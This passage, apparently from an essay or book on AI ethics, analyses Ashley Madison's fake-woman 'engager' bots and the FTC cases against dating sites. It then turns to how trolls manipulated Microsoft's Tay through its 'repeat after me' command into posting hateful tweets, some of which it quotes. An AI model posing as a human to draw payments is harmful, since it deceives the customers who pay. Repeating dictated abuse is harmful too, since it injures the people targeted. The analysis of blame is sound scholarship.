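A few days before the article on the code, Newitz had wrongly estimated that only about 12,000 of the site's 5.5 million female accounts belonged to active women. The estimate relied on three columns of dates in the leaked database, which Newitz took to show when each member had last read a message or chatted. The dates actually showed when an engager had last contacted the member. The company objected that a reporter had misunderstood the fields, as Fortune (2015) reported. Two readers then showed Newitz the code that filled the columns, and Newitz published a correction. The hackers had released only four of about 550 tables, and none of the four recorded any activity by human members.

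Nobody outside the company knows how many real women used the site, but the columns are good evidence about the bots. They show that about 20 million of the 31 million men had received mail from a bot and that an engager had started a chat with about 11 million of them. Later writers often repeat these figures wrongly. Quartz's *Ashley Madison, the dating site for adulterers, is being investigated* describes 20 million men who had checked their inboxes, an interpretation Newitz had withdrawn. Light gives the figures as the number of messages and chats, but each column holds only each member's most recent date, so counting the filled entries gives a number of men. The number of messages was presumably much higher, but the leak does not show how high.

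Newitz counted 70,572 host accounts, 70,529 of them female and 43 male. US regulators later counted 28,417 fake profiles on the site in 2014, all but three of them female. The counts may differ because the leaked database included retired profiles, or because they come from different dates. Even by Newitz's higher count, only about one in eighty female accounts was fake, but each fake woman had contacted nearly 300 men on average, far more than a real member could manage.

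The bots mattered a great deal to sales. According to company documents that Newitz quoted, 80% of first purchases came from men who were trying to contact a bot or read a message from one. Some of these men might have bought credits anyway, to write to a real woman. Light reproduces a chart by Newitz that gives more direct evidence of the bots' effect, showing that income fell when the company turned them off and rose when it turned them on again.

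The company admitted to the bots in July 2016, after new managers had commissioned an investigation by the accounting firm Ernst & Young. Fortune's *Infidelity Website Ashley Madison Is Facing an FTC Investigation* (2016) reports that the investigation found the bots had started conversations with paying customers. The company had stopped using fake profiles in the United States, Canada and Australia in 2014, and in every other country by late 2015, though some Americans were still exchanging messages with foreign bots until then. *Ashley Madison Used Chatbots to Lure Cheaters* (Morris, 2016) quotes the company's new president, James Millership, as saying that "bots are widespread in the industry". That may well be true, but it doesn't make using them good practice, and every customer of a dating site has a reason to want it stopped.

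### What the customers had agreed to

Ashley Madison mentioned the fake profiles in its terms of service. Light copied the terms in January 2016 and found they matched a version from February 2015, before the hack. The company wrote that it "may create profiles" to interact with guests (members who had not paid) and that the messages were "computer generated". The user accepted that he could never meet the people in the pictures and that the exchanges were "solely for your entertainment" and to encourage him to use the service. The company wrote that the profiles were "NOT conspicuously identified as such".

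People sometimes consent to being deceived. A patient in a drug trial may agree to receive either the drug or a sugar pill without knowing which, and her consent is valid because she knows how the trial works. Ashley Madison could argue that its users likewise consented and so cannot complain, since its terms disclosed the use of fake profiles and withheld only which profiles were fake.

The comparison fails in several respects. Researchers must make sure the patient understands the arrangement before she joins. Ashley Madison put its disclosure in a document of about 10,340 words, which takes some forty minutes to read and never uses the word "bot". The link to it was in small, pale type beside a much more prominent "I Agree" button. Meanwhile, the site greeted new members with a promise of thousands of women in their city. The patient is also kept uninformed to help researchers get a result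 she presumably wants, whereas the man's ignorance benefited only the company.

The terms also falsely promised that the company's profiles wrote only to guests and that paying members dealt only with "actual persons". Light points out that the bot for the "guaranteed affair" contradicts this, as does the finding by Ernst & Young. A man who read all 10,340 words of the terms would have concluded that he could trust the messages he received once he had paid.

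Light raises the possibility that some men knew they were talking to programs and enjoyed it. No doubt some did, but the company could have labelled the bots and still kept these men as customers, and it chose not to. A man who had read and understood the terms might have a weaker complaint, because he had consented to talking to bots. His consent doesn't weaken anyone else's complaint, and the company wrote the terms in such a way that hardly anyone would read them.

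### The Federal Trade Commission's two cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. It brought its first case against a dating service in October 2014, before the hack. The defendant, JDI Dating, was an English company that ran 18 websites on which "Virtual Cupids" sent new members winks and messages. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2014) alleged that a computer generated these messages and sent them at fixed intervals after a member enrolled. Non-paying members often had to subscribe before they could read or answer the messages.

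JDI marked each fake profile with a small letter "v" inside a larger "C", but it explained the symbol only in its terms and conditions, which did not show what the symbol looked like. The FTC treated this as no disclosure. Its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2014) requires JDI to tell people before they enrol that some messages will come from computer-generated profiles, and online the notice must be "unavoidable". Truth in Advertising's *Feds Settle with Dating Websites over 'Virtual Cupids'* notes that JDI could keep its Cupids if it disclosed them clearly. Ashley Madison's terms would have fallen well short of this standard.

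The case against Ashley Madison followed in December 2016, when its owner had renamed itself ruby Corp. Four of the five counts concerned data security, the deletion of accounts and a security award that the company had never received. The remaining count concerned the fake profiles. In the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), the agency argued that:

1. until April 2013 the companies represented, expressly or by implication, that messages came from actual women who were interested in communicating with the members;
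2. many of the messages in fact came from profiles that the companies' staff had created;
3. so the representation was false or misleading, which the law on deceptive practices forbids.

The FTC describes the bots differently from Newitz. Its complaint defines an engager profile as a fake profile "created by Defendants' staff", and its business blog describes staff "who communicated as if they were actual female users", which suggests that employees typed the messages themselves. But the complaint also mentions "automated replies, and stock messages", which agrees with the code. The simplest explanation is that people wrote the profiles and programs sent most of the messages, although the leaked emails show that the company also paid some people to chat with men.

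This difference does not affect the FTC's argument. A message from a fake woman is misleading whether an employee typed it, a program took it from a list or a language model composed it. The argument would even cover some real women. In 2015 an engineer at the company sketched a system, apparently never used, that would have credited a woman with 5% of the profit if she engaged a man soon after he had bought credits. She would have been writing for a commission, and the man would have been wrong about her reason. *Fembots and False Advertising* (2015), a note by the law firm Kelley Drye, had already warned companies that it makes no difference whether they mislead customers themselves or "use an army of female robots" to do it.

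The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) forbids the companies to misrepresent the extent to which they use engager profiles, whether they created the profiles on their sites, and how many real users, or real women, the sites have. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order does not ban fake profiles and, unlike the JDI order, does not specify a notice that customers must see. But running an unlabelled Angel would very likely break it, because the order also covers what a site implies. Since 2018 some legislatures have gone further and required certain bots to identify themselves.

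The FTC's judgment was for $8.75 million, and the states' share brought the settlement to $17.5 million. *Ashley Madison Site Owner Paid $1.66 Million to Settle FTC Case* (Reuters, 2016) quotes the New York attorney general's office as saying that the company could not pay that much. The company's own announcement (ruby, 2016) put the payment at $1,657,000, half to the FTC and half to the states. That is about 3.5% of the $47.4 million that the FTC estimated the site had earned in the United States in 2015 alone, and the payment also covered the site's security failures. A company that expected a penalty of this size might decide that the bots were worth the risk.

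### When a developer may deceive

The FTC's argument doesn't depend on whether anyone meant to deceive, but moral blame depends a good deal on intention. To deceive someone usually means to make him believe something false on purpose, and an engager had no purposes. The company deceived the men, using the engager as a forger uses a letter. Johnson's landmine was a poor match for a pharmacy's bot, but it fits this case well because the engager did exactly the damage its makers built it to do.

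In *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust*, first published online in February 2014, eighteen months before the hack, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2015) looked at deceptive software from the developer's side. They asked what deception is, when a developer may practise it, and how deception that involves artificial agents differs from deception among humans only. Asking when deception is permissible suggests that it needs a justification. A rule in that spirit would treat deceptive software as wrong by default and require its developer to justify each exception.

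Some exceptions to a rule against deception are easy to justify. Game designers write characters who lie to players, but players buy the game knowing that this might happen. Security engineers set up fake servers to waste intruders' time, and intruders have no right to accurate information. The only possible justification for Ashley Madison's fake profiles is the one it gave in its terms. It said the profiles entertained guests and helped them learn about the site, but labelled profiles could have done both.

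*Developing Automated Deceptions* is also about trust. The bots harmed real women on the site, whom they never wrote to. Many women told Newitz that they had used the site for years and enjoyed it. Once men knew that a woman writing to them might be a program, they had less reason to believe any woman who wrote.

Almost any moral rule would condemn Ashley Madison, so a default rule is hardly needed there. It would be more useful in milder cases. For example, a shop might give its customer-service bot a woman's first name and make it pause as if it were typing. Nobody at the shop wants to cheat anyone, and perhaps nobody has thought about it at all. Under the default rule, the developer would have to say what the pause is for.

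### Who at the company was to blame

Blame seemed easy to assign because the company intended the men to believe that real women were writing to them, wrote or commissioned the messages, and took the money. It both developed and deployed the bots, so it could not blame a supplier, as the pharmacy might. Nor could it blame users for teaching the bots to behave badly, because the bots were scripted. Salon's writer called it "very deliberate fraud", although he also wondered what was wrong with men who could not recognise a program.

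Only one of these points, the authorship of the words, depends on the bots being scripted. If the engagers had learned from millions of chats which opening lines led to a purchase, and had generated new ones, nobody would have written the most effective lines, and Newitz could not have found them in a list. The men would have been just as deceived, because the company would still have presented a program as a woman. Scripting would matter more for a harm the company had not planned. If a learning engager had sent a man a false invitation to meet at a hotel, and he had driven all night to get there, the company could say that it had never foreseen such a promise. That defense would be weak, because the company had set the engager to send whatever messages kept men paying.

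Scripting did make the deception much easier to prove. The only reason to randomise the bots' start times is to keep men from noticing they were bots. But the emails show the company's intentions just as clearly, and a company that used a learning bot would have emails too.

A company acts through people, and the evidence against Biderman is the strongest. He received the reports on Angels, looked for outside firms to supply more profiles and scolded his staff over the failed automation. BGR reported that when a suspicious customer in California complained to the state's attorney general, Avid Life told the attorney general that "criminal elements" were creating the fake profiles. Newitz found emails in which Biderman and various lawyers discussed how to disclose the bots without admitting wrongdoing. According to this evidence, the company gave the attorney general a false account. Blaming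 criminals also suggests that the company did not see the fake profiles as entertainment for its customers.

Below him were managers, profile writers, translators, contractors and programmers, who differed in how much they knew and how much influence they had. Light describes the lawsuit of a woman who said that the company hired her, on a starting salary of $34,000, to help launch a Portuguese version of the site, and soon told her to create 1,000 fake female profiles. She knew what the profiles were for, but she had taken the job to do different work and had little influence over the company. A programmer who kept the payment system running helped the company earn money from the bots, but he may have known no more about them than the customers did.

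The programmers who wrote the engagers cannot claim ignorance, since one of them wrote in a comment, "Let the engager find itself a man!" They could say that they followed orders. An order reduces people's blame when refusing would have serious consequences for them, or when they have good reason to trust that somebody above them has checked that the task is proper. Nothing in the leaked material suggests threats against the programmers. The excuse of trust is slightly stronger, because the company employed lawyers and published terms of service, and a junior programmer might have assumed that the lawyers had approved the bots. But even a programmer without legal training could see that a man who pays to write to a woman wants a real woman to receive his message.

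Someone else would probably have written the code if these programmers had refused, so one refusal would have protected few customers. But they still wrote it, and if this were an excuse, everyone on the team could use it and nobody would be to blame for the engagers. Gotterbarn's view that computing professionals must think about the people their programs affect seems right here. It asks less of these programmers than of the one who built the X-ray device, because they were already thinking about the customer, while he had overlooked the patient under the machine. They still deserve less blame than Biderman, who could have ended the practice with an email.

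The law dealt with these people unevenly. In the JDI case the FTC charged the owner, William Mark Thomas, along with his company, and he was jointly liable for the full $616,165. In the Ashley Madison case it charged three companies and no individuals. Biderman had left after the hack, and new managers hired in April 2016 dealt with the FTC over bots they had not ordered. Victims had found it hard to complain while the company was using the bots. Morris cites a CNN Money report that customers who disputed a charge were told the company would send records of their activity to their homes, where their wives might open them.

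The order does affect individuals in a limited way, because for five years the companies had to give a copy to every director and manager, and to every employee who supervised the conduct it covers. A supervisor who received a copy and then approved an unlabelled Angel could not claim to be unaware of the order, though the programmer who built the Angel might never have seen it.

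## Tay, 2016: a bot that learned from its users

In March 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay praised Hitler on Twitter. Microsoft had neither intended this nor written the words, unlike Ashley Madison's owner, which intended what its bots did and had staff write their lines. Tay has since become the standard example of a bot that learns from interaction. It fits that description less well than most people who cite it assume, because many of its worst tweets seem to have had little to do with learning.

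### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The bot wrote like a flippant 19-year-old American girl. Microsoft hoped that people of about that age would chat with Tay for fun while its researchers studied "conversational understanding". It promised users that Tay would get smarter the more they talked to it. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours between its first message and its last, or about 100 a minute.

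When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up" and added a clapping-hands emoji. *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016) lists other tweets in which Tay expressed support for genocide against Mexicans and called the game designer Zoë Quinn a "stupid whore". Tay also joined in the harassment of Anita Sarkeesian, a feminist critic of video games. It signed off just after midnight, and Microsoft took it offline and deleted many of the tweets.

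Tay came back a week later. On the morning of 30 March it got stuck in a loop and repeatedly tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" at high speed to itself and several other accounts, Meyer (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously*. It also tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police before Microsoft made the account private again. Microsoft said it had activated Tay by accident during testing, according to The Independent's *TayTweets*. The company did not blame users for this failure, and a company can release unfinished software by mistake whether or not the software learns.

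### Copied, learned or built in

Tay could have come to post an offensive tweet in at least three ways. A user could have dictated it word for word. Tay could also have produced it from what users had told it since the launch, or from its starting material, which was public data and lines by professional comedians. Matthias's argument about learning machines applies fully only to tweets that Tay learned to produce from users after the launch.

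Users could easily dictate Tay's tweets, because it would copy whatever they typed after "repeat after me". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that many of Tay's nastiest tweets were copied this way. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who tried to get an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay. The bot replied that it did not comment on such issues, so he used the command instead. Another feature circled a face in a photograph and put a message over it, and users sent in a picture of Hitler. Judging by threads on the message board 4chan, people there had baited Tay for hours with little success before one of them found the command and another posted instructions.

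Microsoft's public statements do not mention the command, which BuzzFeed News calls a game, but it was almost certainly a rule that somebody had written. To that extent Tay was a scripted bot. The rule resembles the pharmacy's frame "You can safely take ... with ...", whose author wrote no false sentences but let the program produce them. Anyone who read Tay's rule could have seen, without predicting how a learning program would develop, that it let strangers publish almost any text from an account that belonged to Microsoft.

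Tay also posted tweets that users had not dictated. After an ordinary conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within 15 hours, it both called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism. *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes how Tay responded with a remark about rape when the writer teased it for failing to choose between Katy Perry and Taylor Swift.

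Scherer thinks that Tay first repeated trolls' abuse and then learned to produce its own. PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, gives a similar account, in which users filled Tay's data with hateful language through the repeat command, and Tay later used that language on innocent people. This is plausible, since Microsoft designed Tay to learn from conversations. But neither source traces an undictated tweet to anything a user had taught the bot, and a program trained on public posts before the launch might have produced the same sentences. Microsoft described the public data it used as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" but did not identify it further.

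Many of Tay's worst tweets were copies. Some were not, and nobody has shown how many of those came from learning on Twitter. Microsoft could have settled the question by publishing its logs.

### What Microsoft admitted

Microsoft said in an early statement that "as it learns", some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and reflected how some people were talking to it. The company also blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Two days after the launch, it published its fullest explanation in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a post by Peter Lee, a vice president responsible for research.

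Lee wrote that his team had done "a lot of filtering", run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested Tay under many conditions. Microsoft also had a successful chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users. Then a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited a vulnerability in Tay. The team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

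Lee apologised for the tweets but took responsibility only for failing to foresee them. He used the words "attack" and "vulnerability", which in computer security suggest an intruder with some skill, but typing "repeat after me" took none. A coordinated attack also doesn't explain what Tay wrote to the journalist who teased it about pop singers, unless Tay had already learned from the attackers.

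The filters did exist. New America mentions prepared replies on sensitive subjects such as the death of Eric Garner, whom a police officer put in a chokehold in 2014. These precautions are evidence that Microsoft took care and that it expected people to bait the bot. XiaoIce's good record should not have reassured the company much. Lee described the launch as a way to find out whether such a bot would do as well in "a radically different cultural environment", and speech in China is more restricted than on Twitter.

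Lee did not identify the vulnerability, so other developers could not have learned from his post to remove a repeat command. He added that Microsoft could not fully predict misuse "without learning from mistakes", and that doing AI well often means testing it in public.

### The added burden of care

Miller and colleagues, who had been warning since 2008 about programs that modify themselves, strongly disagreed with Lee about experimenting in public. Like Matthias, they stress that a learning program keeps changing after its developers have tested it, and that even competent developers usually cannot tell which part of a neural network caused an error.

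Miller and colleagues argue that none of this works for software that keeps learning. The program soon differs from the version that was tested. When it misbehaves, its developers, however competent, usually cannot tell what in the neural network caused the behaviour, so they can't quickly repair it. They also have few established best practices to follow. And if they release the program to see what it learns, they are experimenting on the public. For these reasons, Miller and colleagues hold that the developer of learning software has "an additional burden of care".

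In their view, Microsoft fell far short of it. The company released Tay without a clear idea of the ways it might develop, which they call "ethically unacceptable and reckless". They adapt an old legal maxim to read "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". Even if the developers could not have anticipated this particular abuse, they should have known that Tay would do something unexpected.

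Recklessness is a serious charge. It means knowing of a risk and taking it without good reason, whereas negligence means overlooking a risk one ought to have noticed. Lee admitted to something like negligence. Miller and colleagues cite Microsoft's filters and stress tests as evidence that it knew harm might follow. But a team can know that strangers will be abusive and still believe that its filters will work. The team was negligent if it held that belief carelessly, and reckless only if it doubted the filters and released Tay anyway. Microsoft has published nothing that settles which it was.

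Miller and colleagues are more convincing when they criticize how Microsoft monitored Tay. They argue that people at Microsoft should have watched the bot for at least the first 24 hours, and that the public would then have seen none of the offensive tweets. This is true only if someone had approved each tweet before it was posted. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds per tweet, that would have required about nine people working at once, which Microsoft could easily have afforded. Microsoft could also have slowed the bot down. Miller and colleagues add that the attackers would have had no audience and would not have known whether their efforts were working. They also question whether Microsoft shut Tay down because of the tweets or because of the outcry, but the published statements do not make the reason clear.

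They also see a hint of deception. Tay's profile identified it as a bot, but that text took some effort to find, while a picture of a young white woman appeared beside every tweet. This is minor compared with Ashley Madison's Angels, because nobody paid to meet Tay and much of its appeal was that it was a machine. A better objection to the picture is that it made Tay seem more human. *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016) quotes an interview with Darius Kazemi, an experienced bot maker, who tries to make his own bots seem "as inhuman and alien as possible". He takes responsibility for whatever they write, but he thinks a nasty remark hurts less when it comes from something that does not seem human. If he is right, Microsoft made Tay's insults worse by giving it a face, whether or not users knew it was a bot.

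Miller and colleagues end with four demands on anyone who develops software that learns from the public:

1. Control the environment in which it first learns, so that good influences accumulate and bad ones stay isolated.
2. Accept better law and regulation, including something like the boards that review research on human subjects at universities.
3. Be unusually open and humble about what nobody knows about the system.
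4. Add more testing, more filtering and other safeguards than ordinary software needs, and wait longer before the public feels its effects.

They suggest using volunteers and a regulated supply of conversation to create the controlled environment. Their model is Candid, a social media platform whose software learned to recognise hostile posts and kept the worst from appearing. The software learned about human conversation without speaking in public. This approach is safer, but it would not have given Microsoft what it was trying to build, a bot that people enjoy talking to.

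The case for review boards rests on the risk to people who never agreed to take part. Miller and colleagues mention a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. The lorry driver, unlike the man in the Tesla, had not agreed to the use of the autopilot. They acknowledge that the autopilot did not learn in their sense, so the point is about experiments in general. Quinn was in much the same position as the lorry driver. A board that asked whom Tay might hurt, apart from the people chatting with it, would have had to consider targets like Quinn.

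Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies automated news, told Popular Science in *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that Microsoft might have softened the reaction to Tay by revealing its data and methods. But New America notes that published training data can sometimes be traced back to the people who wrote it, so an outside reviewer with confidential access might be a better solution.

More testing would have helped most, since one tester who typed "repeat after me" and then a slur would have found the problem. But the command was part of the program before anybody talked to Tay, and a maker of ordinary software should find such a fault too. Miller and colleagues treat Tay's offensive tweets as the result of learning, so their example supports the added burden of care less well than they suppose. This doesn't excuse Microsoft, because the fault was easier to find than a learned one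 would have been.

### Pardon for developers who took care

Salge and Berente, whose column in Communications of the ACM proposed the best-practice test, are more willing to forgive. They judge what the bot did before they judge the people behind it. They ask whether the act broke the law; if not, whether it involved deception; and if not, whether it violated a strong norm and did more harm than good. They think an illegal or deceptive act can still be justified, and give the example of the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that bought random items on hidden online markets, including ten ecstasy pills and a counterfeit passport. The Swiss authorities filed no charges, and Salge and Berente accept that the art justified buying the drugs.

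Salge and Berente find that Tay's racist tweets were legal, because the US constitution protects free speech, and not deceitful, but unethical because they violated the strong norm of racial equality. The findings on legality and deceit are a little hasty. Some countries, including Germany, punish Holocaust denial, and people there could read Twitter. Salge and Berente also count spreading false information as deception, which would seem to cover the claim that the Holocaust was made up. Neither objection changes the conclusion that the tweets were unethical.

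Salge and Berente treat culpability as a separate matter. Following Aristotle, they blame only people who acted voluntarily and knowingly. Nobody forced Microsoft to release Tay, so its culpability depends on what it knew. People who did not know are still culpable if they ignored the industry's best practice. Salge and Berente ask whether Microsoft's developers or the people teaching the bot were responsible for the remark about Hitler, but they don't answer. They mention Microsoft's blog post only as an example of a developer reporting what it learned.

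In March 2016, two days after Tay's launch, the journalist Sarah Jeong published interviews, quoted by Rosenberg, in which bot makers discussed best practice. Kazemi thought Microsoft should have run a million iterations of the bot, read as many of the results as possible and changed the design to remove what it didn't like. The bot maker thricedotted was amazed that anyone would let an algorithm take in unchecked data. Another, Rob Dubbin, regularly deleted offensive tweets by hand from his bot Olivia Taters, and Boing Boing (2016) quotes his shock at how much Tay tweeted. According to MIT Technology Review, the AI specialist Azeem Azhar recommended a filter that would make Tay decline to discuss words such as "Holocaust". The magazine added that Microsoft should have prevented Tay from repeating comments.

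Alex Champandard, who ran a bot that turned pictures into paintings, was more sympathetic. He told Popular Science that people could get most reply bots to produce inflammatory tweets, and that no list of banned words would prevent it. A list of approved replies would work, but it would remove the randomness that makes a bot interesting. He added that such tweets happen, even if only 0.05% of the time, a rate that would make 48 of 96,000 tweets offensive. He is probably right that no precaution could have made Tay harmless. But he also called Microsoft naive, and the company could have removed the repeat command without making the rest of Tay's conversation duller.

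Microsoft's best defense is that these were mostly people with small, slow bots of their own, and that their habits were not an industry standard. That defense hardly excuses the tweets that users dictated. Any competent team would ask what could happen if strangers could make its product publish any sentence they chose. Microsoft seems not to have asked, or not to have acted on the answer, so it was culpably ignorant by Salge and Berente's test. Miller and colleagues would agree, differing here only in how harshly they describe the lapse.

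The two tests lead to different conclusions about Microsoft's responsibility for whatever Tay really learned. Miller and colleagues observe that best practice for learning software in contact with the public was still at an early stage. Under Salge and Berente's test, that would count in Microsoft's favour, because a company cannot ignore a practice that doesn't exist. For Miller and colleagues, it was a reason to keep Tay away from the public.

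Even if Microsoft had removed the command, checked its data, filtered the replies and paid people to watch them, Tay might still have learned over some months, from thousands of ordinary users, to talk about immigrants with contempt, in words that no filter blocked. In that case, Salge and Berente would pardon the developers if they apologised and corrected the fault. Miller and colleagues would probably still object unless the bot had first learned in a controlled environment and a board had approved its release.

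Pardon seems right in that case. But Salge and Berente's test is too generous to whoever enters a new field first, because the fewer standards there are, the fewer a company can be blamed for ignoring. A company without a standard to follow can still ask what it would take to find out more. For Tay, it would have taken a few more days of hostile testing and some people to read the tweets.

### Keeping responsibility with the company

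Neither test does much to settle how much responsibility the bot itself bears. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that it should bear none. She was responding partly to Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots, who had insisted at a symposium that people who held him responsible for his bots did not understand agency. Bryson accepts that a bot is an agent because it changes the world, but chemicals are agents in that sense too. A moral agent is responsible for the changes it makes. Very few agents meet that standard, and even a two-year-old child is responsible only in limited circumstances.

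Her main argument is about policy. She grants that people could set up a legal or moral system that treated AI as responsible, but thinks society would do better to leave responsibility with people and companies. She thinks this would be better for AI too, because a responsible machine might suffer from its unequal relationship with its makers. Nobody is obliged to build such a machine, and governments can refuse to allow it as a product. So her conclusion, unlike Véliz's, does not depend on showing that programs have no inner experience. It conflicts with the view of Miller and colleagues, who draw on Floridi and list the learning software, together with its developers and trainers, among the agents that share some responsibility. It is hard to see what Tay's share could be, since Tay could not sincerely apologise to Quinn.

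Bryson also responds to Champandard, who had written on Twitter, "You don't blame Photoshop for what users make!" She replies that Photoshop is a tool for making things, while a bot is something somebody has made. If Microsoft had sold a kit for building bots and 4% of customers had built abusive ones, we might condemn those customers and still talk about regulating the kit. But Tay was a single bot that Microsoft encouraged the public to talk to, so it was "strictly Microsoft's creation and responsibility".

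This works well for the tweets that Tay composed. The dictated tweets are more like pictures made in Photoshop, because the user chose every word. But people who make an ugly picture in Photoshop have to publish it themselves. Microsoft had built Tay to copy users' words, and Tay posted them from its own account, where Microsoft had built an audience of more than 50,000 followers.

Bryson praised Microsoft for owning its mistake, but she also thought it should have known better, because the established state of the art was higher. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later made a similar point about keeping AI under control. "As designers of AI, it's our responsibility," he said at a book launch, according to IT Pro's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. But a policy that the company must always answer for its bot does not establish that the company was at fault,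 because the policy would apply equally to a firm that had taken every possible care. Bryson's argument therefore covers accountability, and perhaps liability, but does not resolve Matthias's question about blame.

### The users' share

The people who dictated racist tweets to Tay knew what the words meant and wanted others to read them. They are to blame for those tweets, even though the bot was easy to manipulate. That does not settle whether Microsoft is less to blame.

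One party's guilt does not by itself reduce another's, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided like a bill for damages. If a landlord ignores a broken lock for months and a burglar walks in, the burglar's guilt does not make the landlord any less careless. Courts often reason similarly. A stranger's deliberate wrongdoing can relieve an earlier careless person of liability, but usually not if the neglected precaution was meant to prevent that kind of wrongdoing.

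Microsoft foresaw deliberate abuse in general, because it wrote filters against it. Quinn thought that designers in 2016 should ask of anything they build, "how could this be used to hurt someone", and New America also quotes the researcher Caroline Sinders, who called a bot that people can teach to be racist "a design flaw". The trolls therefore do little to reduce Microsoft's blame for its poor precautions. They would reduce it more if they had exploited a weakness that a careful team would have missed. But because of the trolls' part, we can blame the company for carelessness and not malice, which makes its conduct much less bad than Ashley Madison's.

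Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, was inclined to be lenient toward the designers. The rules of politeness vary between cultures and change over time, so nobody can program them all in advance, and preventing a bot from learning bad things may also prevent it from learning good ones. A notice asking people not to send Tay racist tweets would not have deterred the trolls either. He still saw several problems with putting most of the blame on the people who teach a bot. It may be impossible to tell where the bot learned something. If it combined thousands of small lessons from different people, it seems unfair to hold any one of them responsible. Some people also teach it bad things without meaning to, or without knowing that it is learning from them. He expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption.

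Most of these problems concern learned tweets. A dictated tweet usually came from one account, whose owner had typed the offending words in public and could hardly claim to have taught Tay by accident. The more a tweet depended on learning, the weaker the case against any single user. At the far end are users like the pharmacy's customers who truthfully mentioned their painkillers. If users did teach Tay the insults that nobody dictated, Microsoft is the only party we can easily hold responsible for them.

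Some of the trolls probably wanted to embarrass a large company, and others just wanted to see whether the trick worked. Anyone who had Tay insult Quinn was attacking a particular person, which is worse. Quinn would then have had a complaint against both that user and Microsoft, but Microsoft would have been easier to find, since the user may have been known only by a Twitter account name.

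## Whom people blame: studies of news, tweets and judgments since 2016

Microsoft, its critics and other bot makers disagreed about who deserved the blame for Tay's tweets. Researchers have studied whom people actually blame when a program does harm, first in tweets and news stories about Tay and then in experiments. These studies can't establish who deserves blame, because most people may be wrong about that. But reporters, customers and jurors act on such judgments, so users can be blamed unfairly and companies can escape blame they deserve.

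### What Twitter users wrote about Tay

For *Talking to Bots* (2016), Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each by a different user, from the two weeks after its launch. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared notes to catch what the other had missed. They describe two broad reactions.

Some users saw Tay as a victim, a naive program that nasty people had corrupted. One wrote that it had only "held up a mirror" to what people find funny. Several blamed millennials, the people Tay imitated. Other users saw Tay as a threat. They compared it to Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, or suspected that it wanted to learn people's weaknesses. Neff and Nagy find both views unsatisfying because the first treats technology as neutral until somebody spoils it, the second treats it as beyond anyone's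 control, and both give little role to the Microsoft employees who designed the bot.

Neff and Nagy instead propose "symbiotic agency". The psychologist Albert Bandura used "proxy agency" to mean getting something done through another person, as a client does through a lawyer. Neff and Nagy extend this to tools. Users acted through Tay, Tay depended on users for what it said, and users' ideas about what a chatbot is affected how they treated it. As evidence, they cite XiaoIce, which ran on similar technology and behaved well on Chinese networks less public than Twitter.

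This is a reasonable account of how the tweets came about, but it does not show how to divide the blame for them, because two parties can act together without both being responsible. Neff and Nagy give no figures for how many users took each view, and people who add a hashtag to a comment about a scandal are probably not typical even of Twitter users.

### What the newspapers reported

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues gathered 56 news stories about Tay from thirteen online outlets, seven in Spanish and six in English. They started from the most-read digital newspapers in Spain, kept those with at least two stories wholly about Tay, and added The Guardian, The New York Times and three technology titles. Three people coded each story for who was presented as responsible, what had caused the failure and who had been harmed. Their agreement was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement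 and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Twitter users were held responsible in 40% of the stories and Microsoft in 17%. A third of the stories explained the failure as an organised attack, 18% as the result of people and software interacting, and 14% as a fault in the machine-learning code. A third described Tay itself as the victim, some of them calling it a "baby robot", and another 5% described Microsoft as the victim. Only 12% described the groups Tay had insulted, such as Jews, Black people and women, as victims. No story explicitly discussed hate speech and its effects on people.

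Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues think the press adopted Microsoft's version of events. Many stories repeated Peter Lee's claim of a coordinated attack, and 21% repeated Satya Nadella's remarks at a company conference the following week. Reporters had few other sources, since only Microsoft knew how the bot worked. The attack was also partly real, so the stories were not wrong to name users, but too few of them also named Microsoft, which had let strangers dictate the bot's tweets.

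The researchers conclude that everyone shares responsibility for Tay but only its makers must account for it. They count even the bot's environment as responsible for its behaviour, yet they also write that users should answer for their own messages and not for Tay's. These statements are consistent if "responsible" means little more than having contributed, because an environment can contribute to a harm but nobody can blame it. On this reading, the researchers leave open how much blame the trolls deserve. They are more definite about Microsoft, which in their view owed the public both an apology and an explanation of how it would prevent the next failure. The stories largely ignored this second duty.

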